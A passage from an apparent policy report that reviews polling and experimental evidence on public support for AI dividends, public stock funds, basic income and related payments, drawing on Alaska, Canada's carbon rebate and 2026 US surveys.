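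The lack of a state income tax also matters. Alaska abolished its income tax soon after oil revenue surged, so residents have never visibly paid for the dividend. In 2017, 90% favored paying all residents, but only 55% wanted to keep the dividend if it meant collecting an income tax. The questions were different, so the 35-point gap doesn't measure the tax's effect, but it suggests that supporters of a national payment can't assume Americans will see it as free.

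Because the money comes from oil, the ownership claim has a legal basis that few other funds could match. Alaska's constitution calls for developing the state's resources for the benefit of its people, and former Governor Wally Hickel popularized the term "Owner State". The phrase "as owners" in the 2017 survey therefore reminded people of something they already believed. Every respondent heard the phrase, so the 84% agreement doesn't show whether it added support. Some people also accepted the phrase without accepting everything it implies. Among those who opposed paying dividends to millionaires, 74% still agreed that residents, as owners, were entitled to equal shares.

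Equal eligibility may have protected the dividend more than its name did. Another Alaskan cash program, the Longevity Bonus, began in 1972 and paid older residents $100 a month, and later $250. It had an appealing purpose, to reward people who had helped build the state, and a court challenge forced the state to open it to all residents over 65. The state eventually phased it out, while the dividend survived. The programs differed in more than name. The bonus did not come from a fund's earnings, and it went only to older people, so ending it would have taken money from fewer voters than ending the dividend.

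No experiment can now separate these explanations in Alaska, because every respondent already knows the payment as the dividend. The legislature's choices offer one hint about what the word means to politicians. In 2026 lawmakers kept the dividend at $1,000, the same as in 2025, and put the extra $200 into a payment they called energy relief. Alaskans received the money together, but a $1,200 dividend might have led residents to expect the same amount the next year, while a relief payment could end when oil prices fell.

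## Do the design and the source of the money matter more than the name?

Alaska's dividend has kept its name since 1982, so the name can't explain why voters have become much more willing to pay taxes for it and lawmakers less willing to fund it in full. A skeptic about framing would say that voters care about who gets the money, who pays for it and whether recipients have to work. On this view, people use the name to guess these rules, and it has little effect once they know them. The YouGov experiment fits this view, since respondents gave nearly identical answers about "welfare" and "assistance" when the question said who would receive the help.

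Supporters also can't control what a payment is called. If they say "AI dividend", opponents can say "AI tax" or "government takeover", and most voters will hear both. A good name may therefore help only until opponents start campaigning.

If the skeptic is right, changing the rules or the source of the money should affect support more than changing the words, and renaming an unpopular payment should do little to make it more popular.

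### Changing the rules and leaving out the name

Conjoint experiments measure how much each feature of a plan matters by varying the features at random. *What's not to like?* (Rincón, Vlandas and Hiilamo, 2021) reports one run in March 2019 in Finland, which had just finished a two-year trial of basic income for unemployed people. Finns didn't link basic income strongly with one party, because its traditional supporters were left-wing and Green politicians but a center-right government had run the trial.

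Respondents saw four pairs of cash payment plans and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each plan. The plans differed in their recipients, conditions, size, funding, whether they required citizenship, and whether they paid individuals or households. The researchers started with 1,000 people and kept the 653 who took at least ten minutes, finished every task and gave consistent answers.

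| Feature of the plan | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Recipients must look for work or be unable to work | 4.66 |
| No conditions | 4.49 |
| Recipients must do training or community work | 4.17 |
| Higher taxes on the highest incomes pay for it | 4.96 |
| Only people in need receive it | 4.39 |
| Only people in need receive it, and higher taxes on the highest incomes pay for it | 5.27 |

Paying everyone was about as popular as paying only people in need, which surprised Rincón and colleagues. Paying people without conditions was less popular. The most popular way to fund a plan was to tax the highest incomes, and cutting health care, education and pensions was particularly unpopular. But when a plan paid everyone, respondents also liked raising everyone's income tax, and rated it higher than taxing only the rich. The researchers call this "give-all, take-all".

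These results support the skeptic's view that funding matters, but the effects are not large. Requiring people to look for work raised the average rating by only 0.17 points. Aid for people in need rated 0.88 points higher than its average when the rich paid for it. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 3 points, as is common on such scales, the 0.88-point difference would be roughly 0.3 standard deviations. By comparison, the argument about financial freedom moved American conservatives by 0.36 standard deviations.

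The comparison is rough, because the freedom text was a whole argument and affected only conservatives. Each figure in the Finnish experiment is also an average over many random combinations, some odd, and a real proposal could combine several popular features. Still, the conjoint evidence doesn't show that any one rule matters far more than a good argument. It also can't show how rules compare with names, because the name never varied.

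In the experiment, "eurodividend" was only the researchers' term for an amount. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs had proposed paying every resident of the European Union an average of €200 a month under that name. Finns rated plans with this small sum lower than more generous ones, which is a bad sign for an AI payment of $150 a year. But they were judging possible replacements for parts of the welfare system, and people may not mind a small payment that replaces nothing.

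Studies differ on whether the size of a basic income and limits on who qualifies affect support. *Citizens' Opinions About Basic Income Proposals Compared* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Dermont, 2019) reports conjoint experiments in Finland and Switzerland, where about 77% of voters had rejected a basic income in a 2016 referendum. Support was higher in Finland, but people in both countries tended to prefer more generous plans that limited non-nationals' access. In the experiment by Rincón and colleagues, neither a citizenship requirement nor a payment above living costs made a clear difference.

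The way Rincón and colleagues grouped the options may explain part of the disagreement about non-nationals. They combined three residence rules (six months, one year and five years) and compared them with citizenship. A five-year wait excludes many immigrants, so this comparison could miss a preference for keeping out recent arrivals. For AI payments, voters could care whether the money goes to "citizens", as in OpenAI's proposal, or "legal residents", as in Barnes's, and either payment could be called a "dividend".

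### Liking a universal payment but preferring another

Rincón García, the first author of the Finnish experiment, used the same design in Spain that month and analyzed answers from 748 people. The Spanish survey left out the term "universal basic income", partly because people use it to mean different things. When Spain introduced a minimum income for poor households in 2020, many people elsewhere in Europe, including journalists and members of parliament, mistook it for a basic income.

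Left-wing respondents rated universal and unconditional payments higher than people in the center and on the right did, but they rated means-tested payments higher still. Low-income people also preferred means-tested payments to universal ones, though they didn't prefer work-related conditions to unconditional payments. In a poll only about universal payments, many of these respondents would count as supporters even though they prefer means-tested ones.

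Left-wing respondents no longer clearly preferred a means test when higher taxes on top incomes or on capital paid for the plan. Right-wing respondents preferred a universal payment to a means-tested one if cuts to universal public services paid for it. Both groups could therefore support "a payment to everyone" while wanting nearly opposite programs.

Plans for sharing AI wealth could divide people in the same way. A payment funded by new taxes on AI companies and added to existing benefits would resemble the version that the Spanish left accepted, while one that replaced existing benefits would be closer to what the right preferred. Giving both plans the same name might unite their supporters for a while, but probably only until a government published a budget that showed which plan it had chosen.

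Rincón García (2021), in *The Paradox of Universality*, found that neither scientific evidence nor information that matched people's existing beliefs changed their support for policy proposals. The core supporters of universal payments wanted more redistribution and already believed that paying everyone was an effective way to achieve it.

### A check or a tax credit

Americans tend to prefer a tax credit to a government check for the same amount, although the budget cost can be identical.

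In one survey experiment, researchers described two invented programs to about 3,350 Americans. One gave newborns and their mothers $100 a month for approved foods, and the other helped employed people pay for training. Half the respondents read that the government would transfer the money directly to a debit card or bank account, and half read that it would arrive through the tax system. On a five-point scale, support for the tax version was higher by 0.125 points for the food program and 0.136 points for the training program, or 10% to 12% of a standard deviation. The difference for the food program could more easily be due to chance than the difference for the training program.

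People thought the tax version would cost the government less and, for the training program, raise their own taxes less. Republicans strongly preferred the tax version of both programs, while Democrats hardly distinguished between the two versions of the training program.

*Public Opinion, Policy Tools, and the Status Quo* reports a similar preference in three policy areas, strongest among conservatives but shared by liberals in two of them. *Race, "Deservingness," and social spending attitudes* (2020) argues that paying benefits through the tax system also makes racial attitudes less important and changes how people judge who deserves help.

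This effect could come from the design or the description, since a tax credit requires different paperwork from a bank transfer. To test the description alone, the study of the two invented programs used the tax deduction that American homeowners get for mortgage interest. Some participants read that it was equivalent to the government depositing money in their accounts, and others that it was equivalent to a tax cut. The tax description raised support by 0.09 points in one sample and by 0.04 in another, where the difference could be due to chance. Describing a familiar program differently seems to matter less than changing how a new one delivers money.

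The results for the same deduction are also evidence against the idea that voters mainly judge who gets the money. Some people read that households earning $75,000 to $200,000 received about twice as many dollars as poorer households, while others read that poorer households received about twice as much relative to their incomes. Both statements were true. People who read the first understood that the deduction favored richer households, but they didn't support it any less. For unemployment insurance, by contrast, support was 0.12 points higher when the description emphasized that poorer workers received more relative to their incomes.

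An AI payment delivered as a tax credit, or as a deposit in a Trump Account, might therefore get slightly more support from conservatives than a check would. The advantage would be small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and delivering the payment this way would miss some people who don't file taxes.

### Whether the money looks like luck

Supporters of AI payments often call the profits a "windfall", a word that might matter more than the name of the payment. *Social sharing and risk reduction* (2002), by the psychologist Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues, reports that people share uncertain gains more readily than the results of steady work. Kameda and colleagues had predicted this from the hypothesis that hunter-gatherers' food sharing shaped human psychology.

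In *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants gathered resources from a patch with steady returns or one with higher but much less predictable returns. Participants could give resources to one another. Those who used the steady patch hardly shared, while sharing rose sharply over time among those who used the unpredictable patch.

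The experiment suggests why the theory may not fit AI companies very well. The participants shared because each of them might need help later. OpenAI's owners have little reason to expect the public to support them in a bad year, unless they expect a bailout, so they mostly lack a hunter's reason to share. The public may still expect them to share a gain that looks like luck.

Ultimatum games measure both what people offer and what others expect. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither gets anything. When the sum is a gift from the researchers, proposers offer more than 40% on average, and responders reject about half of the offers below 20%. In *Windfalls versus earnings*, 240 university staff and students first had to earn £10 by building a Lego model or sorting screws for about 20 minutes.

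| | Gift money in earlier studies | Earned by building Lego | Earned by sorting screws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | More than 40% | 33% | 29% |
| Offers under 20% that responders rejected | About half | 24% | 12% |

People offered less of the money they had earned, and responders expected less of it. Fewer people enjoyed sorting screws than building the model, and the screw sorters offered and demanded less. Both the amount of effort and whether the money was a gift or a wage seemed to matter.

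The study had no group that received the £10 as a gift, so it relied on other researchers' results for comparison. Its responders also answered a hypothetical question. The pilot study *How selfish is a thirsty man?* included both conditions. Its participants offered 41% of gift money and 33% of earned money, but the researchers judged the two similar after a statistical analysis. In another experiment, 188 college students gave more to charity from windfalls than from money they had earned. People probably share windfalls more generously than earnings, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

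How these findings apply to AI profits depends on whether people think anyone earned them. An engineer who worked 80-hour weeks on a model will probably think the profits were earned. A newspaper editor whose archive helped train the model may think the company was lucky to find so much free text. A third person may attribute the profits to a rise in share prices that has little to do with the engineer's work or the archive. The source of the money was obvious in the experiments, but people would argue about it in a political campaign.

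Winners may not be good judges of whether they deserve their money. *Through the Looking Glass* (Wiese, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,986 people in which luck determined which player's performance counted toward winning. Winners still felt that they deserved their money, even though luck played a large part in the result. People redistributed more when they could see how much others owed to luck and effort.

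Supporters of sharing AI wealth might therefore persuade more people by explaining where AI profits come from than by renaming the payments. That could also fail, since the Dutch respondents who read about inequality caused by things beyond people's control became no more supportive of a basic income.

### Telling people that the money belongs to them

Political scientists have long suspected that citizens watch tax money more closely than oil revenue or foreign aid because they paid the taxes themselves. In *Owning It*, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked whether people would watch other public money as closely if they felt they owned it.

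In a 2017 game in Kampala, Uganda, 1,032 people played the role of Citizen. Others played Leaders, who each received a "group fund" of ten units and decided how much to keep as salary and how much to pass to a Citizen. Before learning the Leader's decision, the Citizen named the smallest transfer they would accept. If the Leader passed on less, the Citizen paid one unit and the Leader lost four. The punishment brought the Citizen no money, so it measured how strongly people objected to a leader who kept too much. Average winnings were about three times the participants' median daily wage.

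In one version, the Citizen received ten units and paid five as a tax, which the researchers doubled to create the fund. In others, the fund came from oil, aid or an unspecified grant, and the Citizen paid nothing. Paying the tax raised the smallest acceptable transfer by 0.42 units.

The researchers then varied only what they told Citizens about the oil money. Some heard that five of the ten units were "the share of the oil money that belongs to you". Others heard that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans and benefit citizens like them. A third group heard only that the money came from oil.

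Hearing about a personal share raised the smallest acceptable transfer by 0.44 units, about as much as paying a tax did, even though the Citizen never held any of the money. A similar message about foreign aid raised it by 0.40 units. Telling the Citizen that the oil belonged to all Ugandans had no significant effect.

Most ownership arguments for AI payments resemble the statement that failed in Uganda. Senator Sanders, for example, says that AI comes from "our collective intelligence". The Ugandan result suggests that people may respond more to a specific personal share. In a $1 trillion fund, each of 335 million residents would have a share of about $3,000, and the government could send a yearly statement showing it. That would be more specific than the word "dividend", which tells people that they own something but not how much.

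However, the experiment measured willingness to punish leaders, not support for creating a payment. It also gives weaker evidence on why the oil message worked, because people who heard it did not report clearly stronger feelings of ownership. The researchers attribute this to a less sensitive four-point scale.

Outside the laboratory, de la Cuesta and colleagues surveyed 2,514 Ugandans across 11 districts and found that messages about ownership increased pressure on leaders there too. *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, a related study by de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, reports experiments on representative samples in Ghana and Uganda in which people demanded as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes. The researchers suggest that many citizens already feel they own all public revenue, and that hidden taxes, such as those included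 in prices, make people less aware that they are paying. If so, the source of public money matters less than political scientists assumed, though it might matter more for AI profits, which start out as private money.

Politicians can also discourage a sense of ownership. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's reserves "my oil". De la Cuesta and colleagues theorize that people who feel public money is theirs expect more from it and get angrier when a government wastes it. A government that tells residents they own an AI fund would risk that anger in years when the fund performs badly.

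### Carbon rebates in Switzerland and Canada

A carbon tax that returns its revenue to residents is the closest real-world test of an AI dividend outside Alaska. The government taxes fuels that emit carbon and pays each resident an equal share, regardless of income or fuel use. Supporters expected the payments to make the tax popular.

Switzerland has had a charge on heating fuels since 2008 and returns the residents' share of the revenue by deducting it from their health insurance bills. Canada's federal government introduced a fuel charge in 2019 in provinces without an equivalent system. It returned about 90% of the money to households there, in amounts that depended on province and family size but not on income. People first claimed the money on their tax returns, but from July 2022 the government paid it every three months.

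Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied both programs in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*. They surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the 2019 policy was introduced, and ran a large survey in Switzerland. Many people in both countries didn't know they received anything, and people generally thought the payments were much smaller than they were. The researchers found little evidence that the payments had increased support for the tax.

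Researchers also told some people how much they personally received. This raised support modestly in Switzerland, but in Canada it may have deepened the political division over the policy. Canadians had heard the parties argue about the tax for years, and an accurate figure from researchers was evidently not enough to settle the dispute.

Both payments were easy to miss. A deduction from an insurance bill looks like a slightly smaller bill, and a line on a tax return looks like part of a refund. Americans may prefer to receive benefits through the tax system, but people can't give a government credit for money they don't notice. An AI payment that arrived as a tax credit could have the same problem.

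Canada's payment also had an unhelpful name, the Climate Action Incentive, since people received it whether or not they did anything about the climate. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Canada Carbon Rebate, hoping to make its purpose clearer. A family of four in Ontario was due $1,120 Canadian that year. Meanwhile, the Conservative opposition campaigned to "axe the tax", and the charge rose from $65 to $80 a tonne in April. In March 2025 Mark Carney, the new Liberal prime minister, ended the consumer charge from April 1, although his own party had introduced it. The last regular rebate went out later in April.

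The new name lasted about 14 months, which shows that a clearer name wasn't enough to save a payment with an unpopular source of money. Canadians saw the price of gasoline every time they filled a tank and saw the rebate four times a year at most. The name's short life is weak evidence that names don't matter, since no group of Canadians kept the old name for comparison and the change came after five years of argument.

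Alaska's dividend is the opposite, with a visible check and a cost that few residents notice. A payment funded by AI stock would be closer to Alaska's, because most households wouldn't see the cost in a weekly bill. A payment funded by a tax on data centers' electricity use, or on AI subscriptions, could be closer to Canada's if companies raised their prices.

### What the word "dividend" already decides

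A government that has chosen the word "dividend" can still vary some features of the payment freely, while others would contradict the name.

| Feature | What "dividend" suggests | Freedom to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | It follows profits or the value of a fund | High. Alaska's has ranged from $331 to $3,284 |
| Delivery | Nothing in particular | High. It could be a check, a tax credit or a deposit in a child's account |
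| Who counts as an owner | Nothing in particular | High. It could be citizens, legal residents or all residents |
| Source of the money | Profits or public property | Some. Yang proposed a sales-type tax and South Korean politicians proposed surplus tax revenue |
| Equal shares | One share for each person | Some. Hammond's first plan paid longtime residents more |
| Means test | None, since shareholders don't have to be poor | Little |
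| Work requirement | None, since shareholders don't have to work | Little |

Company dividends are not equal, because people who own more stock receive more. The equality of a public dividend comes from the idea that every member of the public owns one share. The absence of a means test or work requirement is closer to the meaning of "dividend" itself. If a woman's "dividend" stopped when she turned down a job, she would reasonably conclude that it was an unemployment benefit.

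The job-search rule that Finns liked and the means test that left-wing Spaniards preferred are hard to combine with the name "dividend." A politician who chooses the name hoping to avoid the reputation of welfare therefore gives up rules that reassure some voters. Taxing the rich is popular too, but it makes the payment look more like redistribution than a return on public property. Sanders's plan partly avoids this conflict by collecting the tax in stock, so the public would become a shareholder before receiving a dividend.

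The overlap between name and design limits how well an experiment can separate their effects. Researchers can keep the name and vary the amount, the delivery, the source of the money or who counts as an owner. They can also state all the rules and vary the name, as YouGov nearly did with "welfare". But if they offered respondents a means-tested dividend with a work requirement, some would react to the contradiction between the name and the rules.

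## How people respond to proposals to share AI wealth

Since late 2025, pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people about public stock funds, AI dividends, basic income and guaranteed jobs. Most respondents want the public to get something from AI's profits. They agree much less about what the public should get, and their answers depend a good deal on how pollsters ask the question.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Universal basic income was the only AI policy that a majority of them rejected.

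### The same stock transfer, with and without Sanders

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, just as Sanders was introducing his bill. Its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) included a small experiment. About half the respondents, chosen at random, read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock "to a fund owned by the American public". The rest read the same question with "a Senator" in place of his name.

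| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | "Senator Bernie Sanders" (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Based on Verasight's margin of error for the whole sample, the difference between the two halves could be off by about 5 points either way, so chance could explain the drop. With his name, fewer people seem to have mildly supported the plan and a few more to have strongly supported or strongly opposed it, but those changes are even less certain.

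The drop among Republicans is larger. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 59% of them supported transferring half the stock of AI companies when the plan was attributed to "a Senator", and 48% still did when it was attributed to Sanders. If Republicans made up a third of each half of the sample, the margin of error on that difference would be roughly 10 points. Sanders's name probably did reduce Republican support, but the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to about 20 points.

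The party figures are also hard to reconcile with the 69% total. When Sanders was not named, support was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans. About half the sample would have to be Republican to produce that total, unless people outside these groups were much less supportive.

Among adults under 30, support fell from 81% to 69% when Sanders was named, about as much as it did among Republicans. Support did not change among people aged 30 to 49. Adults under 30 are not especially conservative, so either the name put off some people who weren't Republicans or the drop is due to chance, since the group was small.

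The experiment may understate the effect of Sanders's name, because he had already promoted the plan in an op-ed and some people who read "a Senator" would have known who it was. It also tested only one politician. Members of the Trump administration want the public to own AI stock too, and Trump's name might have raised support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats.

An AI company's name could also reduce support for a proposal. In the same survey, 43% of respondents thought the companies' proposals for regulating AI were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. That question was about regulation, but people could easily be as suspicious of OpenAI's offer of 5% of its stock.

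The 69% measures support for moving stock into a fund, and the question did not mention checks, dividends or who would run the fund. Respondents also couldn't say they were unsure. When Verasight offered that answer elsewhere in the survey, 33% chose it on the companies' motives and 35% on whether the government or the companies should have the final say on AI safety. If a third of supporters and a third of opponents had chosen it on the stock transfer, about 46% of respondents would have supported the transfer and 21% opposed it. Supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but they would have been less than half of respondents.

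### An "AI dividend" on a list of seven

Two weeks earlier, from June 3 to 8, Verasight showed a different sample of 1,000 adults seven ideas and asked them to check every one they would want state or federal policymakers to adopt (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026).

| Idea | Share who checked it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centers and pay all Americans an "AI dividend" from the revenue | 39.9% |
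| Free retraining for all workers, for the best and safest use of AI | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| End tax breaks and other incentives for data centers | 35.9% |
| Tie student loan repayments to employment and income | 24.5% |
| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

The dividend came first, but its lead is small for a survey with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so it's safer to say that four ideas roughly tied. The 39.9% also isn't directly comparable to the 69%, because people who left a box blank didn't necessarily oppose the idea. Someone who mildly likes a dividend might check only the two ideas she cares about most.

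The dividend option combines a tax, a payment and a name. Some people may have checked it to make data centers pay, regardless of how the money was used. More than half of respondents were worried about the health effects of data centers, and over a third wanted to end the centers' tax breaks. The option would probably have received less support if ordinary taxpayers had funded it.

The retraining option was also at a disadvantage because Verasight described it as a way to ensure that workers use AI safely and well, which sounds more like a software course than help for someone who has lost a job.

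### Training, jobs and checks

CSAIP, a group that works on economic policy for AI, and Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned polling firm, tested 79 policies on 56,000 people. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports net support after people read the arguments.

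Of the 79 policies, 61 still had more supporters than opponents, and 48 led by at least 15 points. The 12 most popular all led by at least 40 points, so at least 70% of people supported each of them. Verasight's stock transfer led by 37 points when Sanders wasn't named, which would have ranked it just below those 12, but Verasight's respondents had read no arguments against it.

CSAIP sorted its policies into four groups: taxes, income support, work and training, and ownership and governance. Work and training did significantly better than the other three groups, though not every training program necessarily beat every dividend or public fund. CSAIP also points out that the tax and ownership policies are the least familiar, and people may grow more comfortable with them.

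Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support, compared with about 30 of the 31 that didn't. The second figure is inferred from net support, which should be positive whenever a majority is in favor, since respondents had to pick a side. CSAIP included the policies that didn't mention AI as benchmarks, and many were probably already familiar to people. Still, linking a policy to AI doesn't seem to make it popular by itself.

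CSAIP found particularly strong support for policies that openly move money from corporations and the richest Americans to workers and families, and for policies that hold AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. This is a problem for Peter Barnes, who wants people to see dividends as property income rather than redistribution. If many voters like the redistribution, a campaign that plays it down could lose some of its appeal.

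Another set of figures comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling group. In July 2026 it announced how many voters supported a tax on AI companies to pay for each of four things:

- job training for displaced workers (74%)
- a program to create jobs (74%)
- more generous unemployment insurance (70%)
- universal basic income (59%)

The same tax pays for all four options, so the 15-point gap between training and basic income should mostly come from how the government would use the money. But the announcement doesn't include the exact questions, and the phrase "displaced workers" may account for part of the gap because it presents the recipients as unlucky. The basic income advocate Scott Santens wrote in reply to the post that basic income was the only option that would also help people whom AI had not displaced, such as those who kept their jobs on lower pay. His point is fair, but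 basic income would also go to people who don't seem to need it.

Workers may also prefer to get their share from an employer. In a poll reported in Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, 79% of workers supported rules requiring companies to share AI productivity gains through higher pay, stronger benefits and shorter hours. Free training for displaced workers had 84% support. The least popular idea, an unemployment fund paid for by taxing large companies that replace workers with AI, still had 69%. Higher pay would reward people who work with AI, but retirees, children and people without jobs would get nothing.

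These preferences fit people's stated fears. In Verasight's survey of June 18 and 19, 87% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would lead to job losses, and 72% expected fewer job opportunities. But 63% said AI companies had made no difference to their own finances, and only 25% said the companies had made them worse. For most people the danger is still in the future, and a training program or a guaranteed job is a more obvious response to losing work than a $150 check.

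### Equal owners who would rather work

The former Biden adviser Bharat Ramamurti published results from another Blue Rose survey in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, apparently in late 2025. The firm asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI did almost all paid work. Respondents most often said that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems. An even larger proportion wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters favored private ownership somewhat more than Democratic voters did, but more Trump voters chose broad sharing than private ownership.

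The same people preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. Trump voters, swing voters and nonvoters leaned toward the jobs guarantee, while people who had voted for both Biden and Harris were more inclined toward the basic income. Few liked the idea of being free to pursue their interests instead of working. Even among younger people and nonvoters, who liked it most, fewer than 30% thought it was a good thing.

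Wanting a guaranteed job in a world where machines do nearly everything suggests that people value work for more than the pay. People have to choose between a job and an equal share of the robots only when a pollster makes them. They could have both, as most of the unemployed Austrians in Lehner's study would have liked.

The survey is also better evidence of what people would want in an imagined future than of what they think about the bills in Congress. If nobody earned wages, owning a share of the machines might be most people's only source of income, and equal ownership would look much more attractive than it does to someone with a steady job. Ramamurti himself says the questions don't test specific policies.

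People outside the United States show a similar preference for work. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, and the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI's economic gains, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52% preferred a society with guaranteed jobs and shorter hours, and 39% preferred one with a guaranteed income. In North America the gap was narrower, at 47% to 41%. The participants came from an online research platform, and 67% were under 35, so these figures don't represent the population of any country.

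### Why people think they are owed a share

The same survey is unusual because it also asked why AI's benefits should be shared. The most common reason, chosen by 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% said people should be paid because companies had trained AI on their personal data without consent.

The result seems to favor the inheritance argument made by Herbert Simon and others over the argument for data dividends. The Collective Intelligence Project describes it as support for a "common inheritance", but that is its own phrase for an answer about shared knowledge, which people chose from a list of prewritten reasons. They may also have chosen that answer because it sounds generous and offends nobody. The survey did not test whether hearing the shared-knowledge reason made people more willing to pay for anything, or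 to have others pay.

The reasons also varied by region. In Europe, 41% of participants chose compensation for lost jobs and 39% chose shared knowledge. In the Middle East and North Africa, half chose compensation. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that high youth unemployment explains the result there.

People who accept the inheritance argument may not want the equal shares that Paine used it to justify. When participants considered a fund with a limited budget, 55% preferred to give more money to fewer people in genuine need. Only 54% chose something other than the shared-knowledge reason, so at least some people apparently think that AI's wealth comes from everybody but should go mainly to the poor.

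Their views on cash also changed with the question. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services, such as health care and education, and 10% chose direct cash, the least popular option. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose sending cash directly to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

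The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. That's plausible, since 56% of participants distrusted their government and nearly half named corruption as a worry about any AI fund. But the questions also differed in who would run the services, and a person might trust her town to run a clinic and still not want a distant global fund to run one. Most Alaskans would rather get money directly than let their legislature spend it, so distrust of politicians may raise support for cash payments more than the name of the payment does.

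### Why ownership looks popular in one poll and weaker in another

These results are less contradictory than they look, because one person can answer each question differently. Suppose a woman likes the idea of a public AI fund but doesn't feel strongly about it. When Verasight asks her about the stock transfer by itself, without an "unsure" option, she is among the 69% who support it. Given seven ideas to choose from, she checks only retraining, because her brother has just lost his job. Blue Rose asks her who should own the robots in a world without paid work, and she says everyone. Then CSAIP shows her an argument against public ownership that she hasn't considered before, and she changes her mind. Two of her four honest answers count as support for sharing ownership.

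Support may also depend on who the owner is. Verasight asked about a fund belonging to "the American public", and Blue Rose asked about equal shares for every citizen. In July 2026, Opinion Today (2026), a daily digest of polls, listed a CNBC story under a headline about voters being wary of *government* ownership in companies as the Trump administration took equity stakes. Sanders's fund would combine public and government ownership, since the public would own it on paper but a commission nominated by the president would vote its shares.

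Supporters of a stock fund will naturally talk about the public, and opponents about the government. Neither description is false, and much of the support for the fund could depend on which one people have in mind. Support for a dividend paid from the fund would probably depend less on this framing, since the check would go to a person either way.

Public ownership is also less familiar than training. Most Americans know what a training course is, but few could explain how a sovereign wealth fund works. Support for an unfamiliar idea can be high in a quick poll and then fall as soon as people hear an objection.

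### Who writes the questions

Several of these pollsters and sponsors have their own goals. In March 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, accused Blue Rose of presenting campaign work as research. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* concerns a Blue Rose report on AI and the cost of living, not the surveys on ownership, but the firm's methods matter for both.

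ITIF objects most strongly to Blue Rose's use of false choices. Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping American workers, even at the cost of tech companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they made money while eliminating jobs. Neither option fits someone who thinks that AI will raise wages by making workers more productive. ITIF also notes that the last slide is about which messages increase support for Democrats, and that one test used an advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis.

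Forced-choice questions are rightly criticized, and some of the evidence on sharing AI wealth relies on them. Asking people to choose between guaranteed jobs and a guaranteed income hides how many would like both. It is normal for campaigns to test which advertisement works best, but the results don't measure what voters think before anyone tries to persuade them.

ITIF is less convincing when it says that Blue Rose planted the idea of a rigged economy and then treated 64% agreement as confirmation. In December 2025, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,265 people whether things in America "are rigged for the elite" or "mostly fair for everyone", and 26% chose "mostly fair". The question did not mention technology, both options were blunt, and people could say they weren't sure.

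CSAIP partly answers ITIF's complaint by showing its respondents a case against every policy. But the result depends on the strength of that case, and a group that wants to share AI's gains has little reason to look for the most damaging objections. CSAIP calls its objections "strong" in one place and "very short" in another. An opposing campaign would have months and a large budget to develop better ones.

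ITIF's view has some common ground with CSAIP's polling, which Blue Rose carried out. ITIF says pollsters should have asked about how badly governments help workers who lose their jobs to technology, and help for those workers is among the most popular ideas in the polling.

### Experiments with stories about AI

Even if politicians can't choose a payment's name, the way they describe AI might make people want the payment. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. A control group of 3,304 read no statement.

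In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Reading a pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 points and reading a balanced one raised it by 4, while reading an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic statement were also more likely than those who read the optimistic one to support taxing companies that use robots.

Support for redistribution, by contrast, rose slightly and to a similar degree after all three statements. Respondents could pick any number of nine policies, four of which the researchers classed as redistribution: minimum wages, a universal income, lower taxes on labor and unemployment benefits. In their discussion, Battiston and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the statements didn't increase demand for redistribution. Both could be true if reading anything at all about AI made people pick a few more policies.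 Support rose even among people who read the optimists' statement, although they had become less keen on government action.

Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), in which workers watched a video of AI performing the core task of their occupation. The video affected support for restrictions on technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for traditional redistribution. Alarm about AI may therefore do more to build support for taxing AI or slowing it down than for sending people payments.

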